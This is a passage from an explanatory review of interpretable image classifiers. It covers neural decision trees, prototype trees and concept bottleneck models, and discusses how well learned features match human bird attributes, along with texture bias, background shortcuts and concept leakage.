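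Attribute labels had almost no effect on classification accuracy. With a weight of λ = 0.2, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.9% on CUB and rose from 98.0% to 98.1% on AwA2. Agreement with the attributes was already high at that weight, and higher weights improved it only slightly. The class labels are therefore compatible with human attributes, as the theory predicts, but this doesn't show that training on class labels alone produces those attributes. If it did, λ would hardly be needed. The model still receives the attribute values of every species even when λ is low, so lowering the weight doesn't reduce the annotation required.

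The agreement score is plain accuracy, which is a poor measure for rare attributes, and it relies on attribute values for whole species rather than individual photographs. In one of the paper's examples, the model misidentified a green kingfisher in flight because its output for "black wings" was "no". That output was wrong for the species, but arguably right for the photograph because the black was not visible in it.

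The user study also covered only versions with attribute labels, because the label-only version's features have no names to show. Participants saw a bird and two sets of three attributes, each from a different model, and chose the set that fitted the picture better. They preferred the two-network tree to a ResNet that combines all attributes in a linear head in 48% of cases, preferred the ResNet in 17%, and found the sets equal in the rest. An ordinary tree on predicted attributes did almost as well against the ResNet (46.5% to 21%). This suggests that trees select more relevant attributes than a linear head does. Researchers could have tested the label-only version by showing people pictures with and without one of its features and asking them to sort new pictures, much as Zimmermann and colleagues did for ordinary units.

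### Softening the steps

An older way to get a gradient through a tree is to send every picture down both branches at once. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, did this with trees that work directly on pixels. Each branching point has a filter w, with one weight per pixel, and a constant b. The probability of going right is

p = σ(β(x · w + b))

where x is the picture, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how decisive the step is. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class. To explain a prediction, the researchers take the most probable leaf and list the filters on the way to it.

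On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a tree with eight levels reached 94.45% accuracy when it learned from the labels alone. When it learned from a mixture of the labels and a neural network's predictions, it reached 96.76%, which closed about half the gap to the network's 99.21%. In Ali and colleagues' arrangement, the network learns partly from the tree instead.

The evidence that the filters are interpretable comes from pictures of them. One filter, at a step where only 3 and 8 are left, responds to ink in the two places that would close a 3 into an 8. In a tree that predicts the outcome of Connect 4 games, the first filter separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from those with pieces in the centre. These interpretations are plausible because each position on a game board has a fixed meaning, and the digits are centred in their images. A bird's wing can be anywhere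 in a photograph, so a filter tied to fixed pixels can't find it.

Frosst and Hinton also add a penalty that pushes each step to send half of the examples each way, because training otherwise tended to get stuck with steps that sent nearly all examples the same way. For a step that sends a share α to the right, the penalty is proportional to −½ log α − ½ log(1 − α). This expression equals 0.69 for an even split and 1.20 if only 10% go right. Like a limit on depth, the penalty would steer a tree for birds away from rare attributes, at least near the top, where the penalty is strongest.

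Adaptive neural trees, which Tanno and colleagues published in 2019, replace the filters with small neural networks. According to *A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (2019), these trees can grow to any depth and learn a new representation at each branching point and along each branch. This makes the steps more powerful but harder to interpret, because branches no longer share a list of features, and a quantity that corresponds to "striped" in one branch may not exist in another.

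### Steps that compare groups of classes

A neural-backed decision tree starts from an ordinary classifier. In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) took the last layer's weights for each class and grouped classes with similar weights, pair by pair, until all the classes formed one tree. Each group's weights are the average of its members' weights. At each branching point, the network scores the two groups by multiplying the picture's features by each group's weights, then follows the group with the higher score. The researchers then trained the network further, or retrained it, with an extra loss that rewards correct predictions by the tree.

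The trees are nearly as accurate as the original networks. The difference is within 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the tree reaches 75.3% compared with 77.2%. The effect of the extra loss varies with the dataset. With hard steps and no extra loss, a ResNet18's tree reaches 94.3% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but only 57.6% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Adding the loss raises the CIFAR-100 accuracy to 74.3%. An ordinary classifier's features thus separate a few broad groups well, but not a long series of finer ones.

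Each step asks which group of classes a picture resembles more, and the groups have no names at first. Wan and colleagues get names from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. If one branch contains cats, dogs and horses, the narrowest WordNet term that covers them all might be "mammal". They then test the name:

1. Propose a meaning for the step, such as "animal or vehicle".
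2. Collect pictures of kinds that the network has not learned, such as elephants.
3. Run them through the step and count how many go to the branch that the name predicts.
4. If few do, try another name.

At the first step of a CIFAR-10 tree, 80% to 95% of the pictures from unseen kinds of animals and vehicles went the right way, compared with 50% for guessing. Unseen kinds make a better test than the training classes, because a step that had only memorised ten classes would not be expected to sort elephants correctly. The fourth instruction weakens this test, because if researchers try several names on the same pictures, the best one will look more accurate than it is. The final name therefore needs a test on new pictures.

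Other pictures suggest that the step responds partly to backgrounds and textures that usually accompany animals and vehicles, which its name doesn't mention. The network sent 88% of seashore pictures to a branch that Wan and colleagues describe as "vehicle with blue context", although the pictures contain no vehicles. It also sent 90% of teddy bear pictures to the animal branch. Pictures of elephants on grass can't reveal the influence of background, because the network would send them to the same branch whether it responded to the elephant or the grass.

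The groups also depend on the network. The tree from a wide ResNet with 97.6% accuracy puts all the animals together, while the tree from a smaller ResNet with about 94% accuracy puts a frog, a cat and an airplane in the same group. Wan and colleagues conclude that more accurate networks have more sensible hierarchies, but two networks are weak evidence for this. Measurements by Zimmermann and colleagues suggest the opposite for single units, although single units and groups of classes may not behave alike.

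None of this encourages individual units to represent individual concepts, because rotating the features and the class weights together would leave the groups, the steps and the predictions unchanged.

### Steps that look for a patch

In a ProtoTree, each step checks whether a picture contains something similar to a learned example. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, designed it for datasets such as CUB. A convolutional network computes a list of features for each position in the picture, and each branching point has a prototype, which is a list of the same length. The step finds the position whose features z are closest to the prototype p and computes

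probability of "present" = exp(−‖z − p‖)

A distance of 0.1 gives 0.90 and a distance of 2 gives 0.14. During training, every picture goes down both branches with these weights, so the gradient reaches both the prototypes and the network. Class labels are the only annotation used. After training, Nauta and colleagues replace each prototype with the closest patch from any training picture, so that people can see it as part of a real photograph. They also remove branches whose leaves hardly favour any class. They report that they could then send each picture down only one branch at each step without losing accuracy.

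The final tree for CUB has about 200 prototypes and uses about eight of them to classify a bird. An earlier design, ProtoPNet, compares each bird with 2,000 prototypes. In one example, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager because the picture matches the prototypes for a red chest and a black wing but not the one for a black stripe near the eye.

People who looked at the patch supplied the words "red chest". The network computes only a distance, which could be small because of the colour, the texture of the feathers or the shape of the body. Later studies of misleading prototypes cast doubt on whether the patches show what the network responds to. Nauta and colleagues illustrate their prototypes with pictures but don't compare them with CUB's attributes, although they could have, since each prototype gives a yes or no for every photograph.

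The tree's structure also gives less reason than Alaniz and colleagues' design to expect general attributes. Each ProtoTree prototype belongs to one branching point, and 200 prototypes for 200 species means roughly one leaf per species. A prototype near the top has to divide many species, so a widespread marking is useful there, but one near the bottom may only have to separate two similar sparrows, and any difference between them is enough. Rotating the network's features and the prototypes together leaves all distances unchanged, so this design doesn't encourage unmixed units either.

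### A tree fitted after training

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán follow a procedure that Hada and colleagues published in 2024. They train an ordinary convolutional network, freeze its features, and replace the remaining layers with a tree that imitates them. The method examines an ordinary classifier, because they add the tree after training and it can't influence what the features mean.

Their experiments used LeNet-5, a small network, on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags. A tree whose steps use weighted sums of several of the network's 400 activations had a test error of 11.7%, about one percentage point more than the network itself. It needed only 12 leaves. Trees that test one activation at a time did much worse:

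| Tree | Test error | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 11.7% | 12 leaves |
| One activation per step, same training method | 21.8% | 4,400 nodes |
| One activation per step, CART | 23.4% | 5,567 nodes |

The Fashion-MNIST result is the clearest sign in these studies that an ordinary head leaves features mixed, because single activations performed poorly even with 6,000 training images per class. The CUB result of Alaniz and colleagues could instead be due to a shortage of data, since large trees need many examples and CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species.

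Keeping the tree small makes its steps complicated. The first step combines 122 activations, and the one that separates sneakers from bags combines 32. To interpret the steps, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán map which parts of the picture the activations cover. The step for sneakers and bags concentrates on the upper left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has a gap. Another step concentrates on the space between trouser legs. These maps show which parts of the picture the network uses, but not what it responds to there.

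They also edited a picture of a bag that the network had mistaken for a shoe. The bag lacked the usual corner, and when they drew one in, both the network and the tree classified it correctly. In another test, they switched off all the activations that a given step doesn't use, and the network could then recognise only certain classes. Both tests are interventions, so unlike example pictures, they provide some evidence that the network uses these features. However, the edit is a single case, and the pictures are small and centred.

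### Learning from the differences between two objects

Networks can also learn features by comparing objects instead of classifying them. Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016), in *The red one!*, trained a network to predict which attributes distinguish two pictured objects, such as a cat and a sofa. The network computes 573 values for each object, one per attribute, using the same weights for both. It then compares the two values for each attribute to predict whether the objects differ in that attribute. During training it might learn that "has a tail" distinguishes a cat from a sofa, but never which of the two has the tail.

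The researchers then looked at the 573 values for objects outside the training set and counted an attribute as present if its value exceeded 0.5. These predictions had an F1 score of 0.61 against human annotations. A network trained directly on each object's attributes scored 0.58, and random guesses based on each attribute's frequency scored 0.12.

Of the designs covered here, this one scores highest against human attributes, but that score is weak evidence of what networks can learn from class labels alone. The training data include the names of all 573 attributes and cover every pair of training objects. Once we know whether the cat has a tail, the list of pairs that differ in "has a tail" determines whether each of the other objects has one, so the data lack only one bit per attribute. It is therefore unsurprising that the network did as well as one with direct supervision.

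Lazaridou and colleagues chose this training signal because success in communication could later replace it. A second network would have to identify the right object from the attributes it received, so nobody would need to supply a list. That would be much closer to learning without attribute labels, but the 2016 experiments had no second network. Two people, one of them an author, each saw 100 pairs of pictures with the attribute the network rated as most distinctive. They agreed on which object was meant in 78 cases, compared with about 50 expected if both had guessed.

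### Attributes, users or example pictures

The tests differ so much that the designs can't be ranked:

| Design | Annotation besides class labels | What one step or feature tests | Evidence of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-network tree, label-only | none | a learned yes-or-no feature | classification of unseen kinds |
| Two-network tree, with attributes | attributes of each species | a named attribute | accuracy on attributes, user study |
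| Soft decision tree | none | a weighted sum of pixels | pictures of filters |
| Neural-backed tree | none in training, WordNet for names | similarity to groups of classes | sorting of unseen kinds |
| ProtoTree | none | similarity to a patch | pictures of patches |
| Tree fitted after training | none | a weighted sum of activations | location maps, interventions |
| Network for pairs of objects | attributes that differ in each pair | a named attribute | F1 against attributes, two people |

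Both designs that were scored against attributes received attribute information in training. For designs trained only on class labels, the strongest evidence is the sorting of unseen animals and vehicles, which concerns broad categories rather than properties such as stripes.

The label-only tree of Alaniz and colleagues would be easy to test directly. Its 42 features for CUB already give a yes or no for each photograph, so researchers could compute the fidelity score and a shuffled baseline without any retraining.

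## What do the features encode when they do not match human attributes?

A feature that matches nothing on an attribute list may still respond to a cue that helps predict the class. People can name some of these cues at once, such as fur texture or a forest background, but can't see others at all. To find out what such a feature encodes, researchers change only one cue in a picture, or test the network on pictures in which the cue no longer predicts the class.

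### Texture in place of shape

People recognize a cat covered in elephant skin as a cat, but many networks classify it as an elephant. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 such pictures by combining the shape of one object with the surface of another. Among answers that named one of the two objects, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 17.2% for a VGG-16.

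Texture is often enough to classify ImageNet pictures. A network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A small-patch network trained on these pictures reached only 10.0% on the same measure. When shape and texture indicated different classes, a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, although its architecture and class labels were the same as before. The features a network learns therefore depend on which cues predict the labels in its training pictures.

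Later researchers have doubted that the original test measures texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the method spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares to destroy the overall outline, used a 6 × 6 grid to destroy local shapes too, smoothed away texture with a filter, and removed colour. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each observer kept:

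| Observer | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

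Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. But by their own measurements, the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so the drops to 27.6% and 79.5% do not compare the two cues fairly. The comparison between observers is sounder because they all saw the same pictures, and it shows that better training brings networks closer to people.

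Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that the original pictures are often hard to recognise. When networks could choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. A ratio of the two also hides how well a network recognises either, since 8% for shape and 2% for texture gives the same preference as 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues made separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures, and scored how high the right class ranked among all the network's guesses. By this measure, a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, which is neutral, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. The larger models they tested, versions of OpenCLIP and DINOv2, preferred shape.

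Models that combine vision with language also favour shape, even on the old pictures. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) measured shape preferences of 52.9% to 73.8% when such models answered multiple-choice questions. Changing only the wording of the question moved one model's shape preference between 49% and 72%, so the model had features for both shape and texture, and the prompt affected which one decided the answer. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still reports that standard vision networks favour texture, but it used the type of mixed picture that Kim and colleagues criticise.

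A network that relies on texture can still match some human attributes for birds. Kim and colleagues define texture as a repeating pattern, which includes wing stripes. Such a network might have a good feature for "striped wings" and a poor one for "hooked bill".

### Backgrounds that give away the species

A bird's surroundings are easy to name but are not an attribute of the bird. *Concept Bottleneck Models* tests how much a network relies on them. The researchers cut the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training pictures, each species had its own type of background. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, might all appear on forest paths. The researchers shuffled the pairing for the test pictures, so the cuckoos might appear in coffee shops instead.

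An ordinary network trained on the pasted pictures misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 17.5% on the original CUB photographs. Pasting may itself make birds harder to recognise, but the network had clearly learned to use the places to identify them.

This test links species to background much more strongly than real photographs do, but the link in real photographs is harder to remove because ducks do live on water. A feature that detects water could therefore score well against "webbed feet" on ordinary test photographs, and the error would show up only in photographs of ducks away from water, such as on a lawn.

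### Species that share only a file format

Some features group classes that share no visible property. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) created such a group on purpose. They picked 100 of the 200 CUB species at random and saved their photographs with strong JPEG compression, which leaves small errors that people barely notice. They then trained ProtoPNet, which compares each bird with about 2,000 learned example patches, or prototypes.

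The networks learned to use image compression as a cue. When Hoffmann and colleagues replaced a compressed test photograph with the original, the similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply and accuracy fell, although a person would see the same bird in both versions.

Training on class labels rewards this cue, as it rewards a marking, because it helps identify the species. The network can use compression to determine which half of the species a bird belongs to. This provides one of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the bird, the most that a yes-or-no test can provide. But someone who looked at the 100 species in one half would see only an arbitrary list, and might conclude that the network had memorised them.

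Altering the picture can distinguish these two explanations. If a feature detects compression, compressing a photograph of any other species should activate it. If the network has merely memorised a list of species, only changes that make one bird look like another should affect the feature.

### A prototype that matches the wrong part

The compression experiment also shows how a plausible explanation can mislead. ProtoPNet explains a decision by displaying the prototype next to the matching part of the new photograph. A person sees two similar wings and assumes that they explain the match, but the display doesn't show that the file format contributed to it.

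Hoffmann and colleagues tested the displayed location in a second experiment. ProtoPNet computes the distance d between a prototype's features and those at each position in the picture, and converts it to a similarity score:

similarity = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A distance of 1 gives a score of 0.69, and a distance of 0.02 gives about 3.9, close to the level of 4 that Hoffmann and colleagues call very high. They took photographs in which a prototype of a bird's head correctly matched the head, then searched for faint noise that would lower the score on the head and raise it on the stomach without changing any pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The changed photographs looked the same to people and the networks still named the right species, but the head prototype now matched the stomach, in some cases better than it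 had matched the head.

So two patches can be close in the network's features without looking alike. The noise experiment is weak evidence about everyday errors because ordinary photographs don't contain noise designed to have this effect. The compression result is more worrying because pictures collected from several sources often have mixed file formats. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered pictures made the prototypes more robust but reduced accuracy. The same caution applies to ProtoTree's patches.

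### Is the network wrong, or is the list too short?

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that we should expect mismatches unless people supervise the concepts. Without supervision, they say, a model's representations will take whatever form minimises the loss. They add that equally accurate models can work differently inside, so an explanation that is correct for one may be wrong for another. The eight bird species, with their 840 equally good sets of features, illustrate the same problem.

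One proposed solution is to build the concepts into the model, as in the language model Steerling-8B. Its developers labelled a large collection of text with more than 33,000 concepts and trained the model to pass its predictions through units for those concepts, plus a remainder for everything else. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

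This is good evidence that concept supervision is practical, but it doesn't show that networks fail to learn human concepts without it. The lamp detectors in scene networks show that networks sometimes do learn such concepts from ordinary training. Minimising the loss can produce a lamp detector if lamps help to tell scenes apart. Madsen and colleagues have better support for their claim that ordinary training doesn't guarantee such features.

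The opposing view is that the human list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, considers this the normal case, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every useful concept. He states what a complete list would require:

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The formula means that once we know the concepts C, the picture X reveals almost nothing more about the class Y. A list of concepts without "scales" fails this test if one of the classes is "reptile". CUB's per-image annotations seem to fail it too, since accurate networks use evidence that is missing from the annotations.

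Some features that match nothing on a list of concepts can still be named. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) starts with a network trained on broad concepts such as "contains vegetables", each represented by a list of numbers instead of a single unit. Hill and colleagues ran a sparse autoencoder on these numbers, separately for pictures in which the network detected the concept and pictures in which it did not. This produced narrower concepts, such as "contains onions", that the training labels had not included. They conclude, after an evaluation that included a user study, that people can interpret the new concepts. This supports the idea that concept lists are too short, but the network had already received labels for the broad concepts, which may have helped organise its features.

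Suppose a unit in a bird classifier activates for certain species, and nobody can say what those birds have in common. A researcher could test it on photographs from other sources, with different cameras, file formats and backgrounds. If the unit had relied on file compression or backgrounds, its link with the species should disappear. If it still activates for the same species, people could study photographs that do and don't activate it, then try to sort new ones, including some of species the network has never seen. Success would suggest that people can recognise the property, even though it was missing from the list of human attributes. An expert could then propose a name for it, and the researcher could edit that property in a picture to see whether the unit responds.

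If the unit responds the same way to images from a different source but people can't learn to sort the pictures, neither view is quite right. The network may have found a real regularity that people don't perceive, and human concept labels wouldn't help it find more such regularities. Showing that several networks learn the same feature wouldn't prove that the regularity is real, because they could all have picked up the same background.

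The unit that responded to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws would be a good candidate for such tests, because a list of parts is unlikely to include "touches the ground".

### Training on attribute labels

Class labels only loosely constrain which features a network learns, so the obvious remedy is to label the attributes as well. In a concept bottleneck model, one layer has exactly one unit per attribute, and each unit is trained to predict its own attribute. The head takes only those units as input. With 112 bird attributes, for example, the head has to predict the species in a photograph from 112 numbers.

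*Concept Bottleneck Models* compares three ways to train such a network. Independent training teaches the units and the head separately, and the head learns from the true attribute values. In sequential training, the head learns from the values that the units predict. Joint training adjusts everything at once to minimise

class loss + λ × (sum of the attribute losses)

where λ sets how much the attributes count. On CUB it was only 0.01.

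| Network | Birds misidentified | Attribute values wrong | Birds misidentified after backgrounds change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% | 48.2% |

A linear probe on the features of the ordinary network, which was trained only on class labels, predicted the attributes with an average F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the bottleneck units. Attribute labels therefore improve even linear decoding of the attributes, and joint training lowers accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points.

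Attribute labels also reduce the errors that backgrounds cause. A unit for red wings has to work for several species, each with its own background in training, so no single background predicts red wings well. But the bottleneck models still misidentified almost half of the birds after the backgrounds changed. Their error on the attributes rose to only about 7%, so a moderate number of wrong attributes was apparently enough to cause many misidentifications.

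A bottleneck also lets people correct the network. If the network mistakes a black wing for a brown one, a user can change the values of the colour units and the head will recalculate the species. In experiments, these corrections substantially improved accuracy on birds, most of all with independent training. But with joint training on knee X-rays, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error when λ was too small. In that case, the units' values were accurate enough for the original head to work, but they no longer represented the concepts the units were named after.

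### Right answers from the wrong part of the bird

A unit can predict an attribute accurately without relying on the part of the image that shows it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a unit. The units for wing pattern depended on the entire bird, and the map for leg colour did not highlight the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found similar results, including concept predictions that depended heavily on the bird's eye.

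Both studies used maps that may be unreliable, and Margeloiu and colleagues concede that existing methods may not suit concept units. But the blurring experiment by Saralajew and colleagues doesn't depend on such maps, and it points to the same problem.

### Units that carry more than their name

Suppose three species have striped wings, and the unit for "striped" outputs 0.7 for one species, 0.8 for another and 0.9 for the third. All three values count as yes, so the unit is perfectly accurate, but a head that receives the exact value can distinguish the three species. Researchers call it leakage when a concept unit passes on information that the concept doesn't contain.

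Margeloiu and colleagues exposed leakage by training networks to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 3, using only one of ten clinical signs at a time. A model given the sign's true value made typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80 grades. A jointly trained bottleneck, which had to estimate the sign from the X-ray, made errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so its single unit must have carried other information about the grade. With independent training, the errors were mostly close to those of the model given the true value.

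Rounding each unit to yes or no would prevent its exact value from revealing the species, which is an argument for one-bit features. Ali and colleagues used one-bit features on aYahoo, but on CUB they allowed 16 levels per feature, so a single feature could encode both stripes and part of the species. Even one-bit units can leak information about the species if their mistakes follow a pattern, for example if "striped" is wrongly on for one particular plain species.

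There are several ways to measure leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) subtracts the best accuracy the true concepts allow from the model's accuracy. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares how much information the predicted and the true concepts carry about the class and about one another. A negative difference means the unit has learned its concept poorly, which can hide leakage.

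A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the information scores to four designs. The plain bottleneck model had a class leakage of 0.052, and ProbCBM had 0.108. ECBM scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful. When he trained bottleneck models on CUB with fewer attributes, the models that limited leakage lost more accuracy. If the list of concepts lacks "scales", a model can recognise reptiles only if that information gets through some other way. He calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds properly when people correct its concepts. To encourage this, he proposes training the model to predict the class well with all the concepts corrected. The onions that Hill and colleagues found inside "contains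 vegetables" are also leakage by the usual definition.

Leaked information raises the dispute over mismatches again, because it could be a real property that nobody listed or a cue such as the background. We can't tell which from an information score. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that when the list of concepts is incomplete, no concept model can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not.

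### A few labels, or names from another model

Complete attribute labels may be unnecessary if a few are enough to guide the features. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tried this with small networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. They labelled about 83 of 96,064 training examples as red. For those examples, an extra term in the loss pulled the features towards the first axis:

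penalty = 1 − z · v

The network's features form a vector scaled to length 1, and the researchers chose one axis in that space to represent red. All 60 training runs placed red on that axis. In the run they selected for its clean separation, removing the red component raised the error for red from 0.00 to 0.28 and left lime, cyan and purple unchanged. Permanently deleting the axis also damaged cyan, until they added a term that pushed other colours away from the axis.

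A few labels can thus select one arrangement of features from many that serve the task equally well, whereas a linear head does not. But redness is simple to compute from three colour values, and these networks reconstructed colours instead of classifying pictures, so there is no reason to expect 83 labelled wings to work as well for stripes.

A vision-language model can also supply the labels. In a label-free concept bottleneck model, CLIP scores how well each training picture fits a phrase such as "striped wings", and the network's units learn to reproduce those scores. No one has to annotate the pictures, and a language model can write the list of phrases.

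*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared three designs of this kind with expert annotations on three datasets. The supplied labels sometimes differed considerably from the experts', even when experts had chosen the phrases. The models often still predicted the class correctly from poor concepts, so high class accuracy is no evidence that the concepts are right.

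Debole and colleagues also measured leakage, starting with the concepts least related to the class. They trained one simple classifier on the true values of these concepts and another on the model's predicted values. If the second classifier is more accurate, the units must contain extra information about the class. Accurate concepts could still do badly on such quality tests.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checked for leakage differently, by shuffling the concept values among the training pictures. The shuffled values no longer describe the pictures, so a model that passes on only the concepts should no longer be able to predict the class. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but the label-free model leaked strongly because its head could predict the class from the exact values of the units.

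In the tests by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP came closest to people in the cues it used, and two of the three designs that Debole and colleagues examined take their labels from it. A model can recognise objects using much the same cues as people and still be unreliable at identifying attributes such as striped wings.
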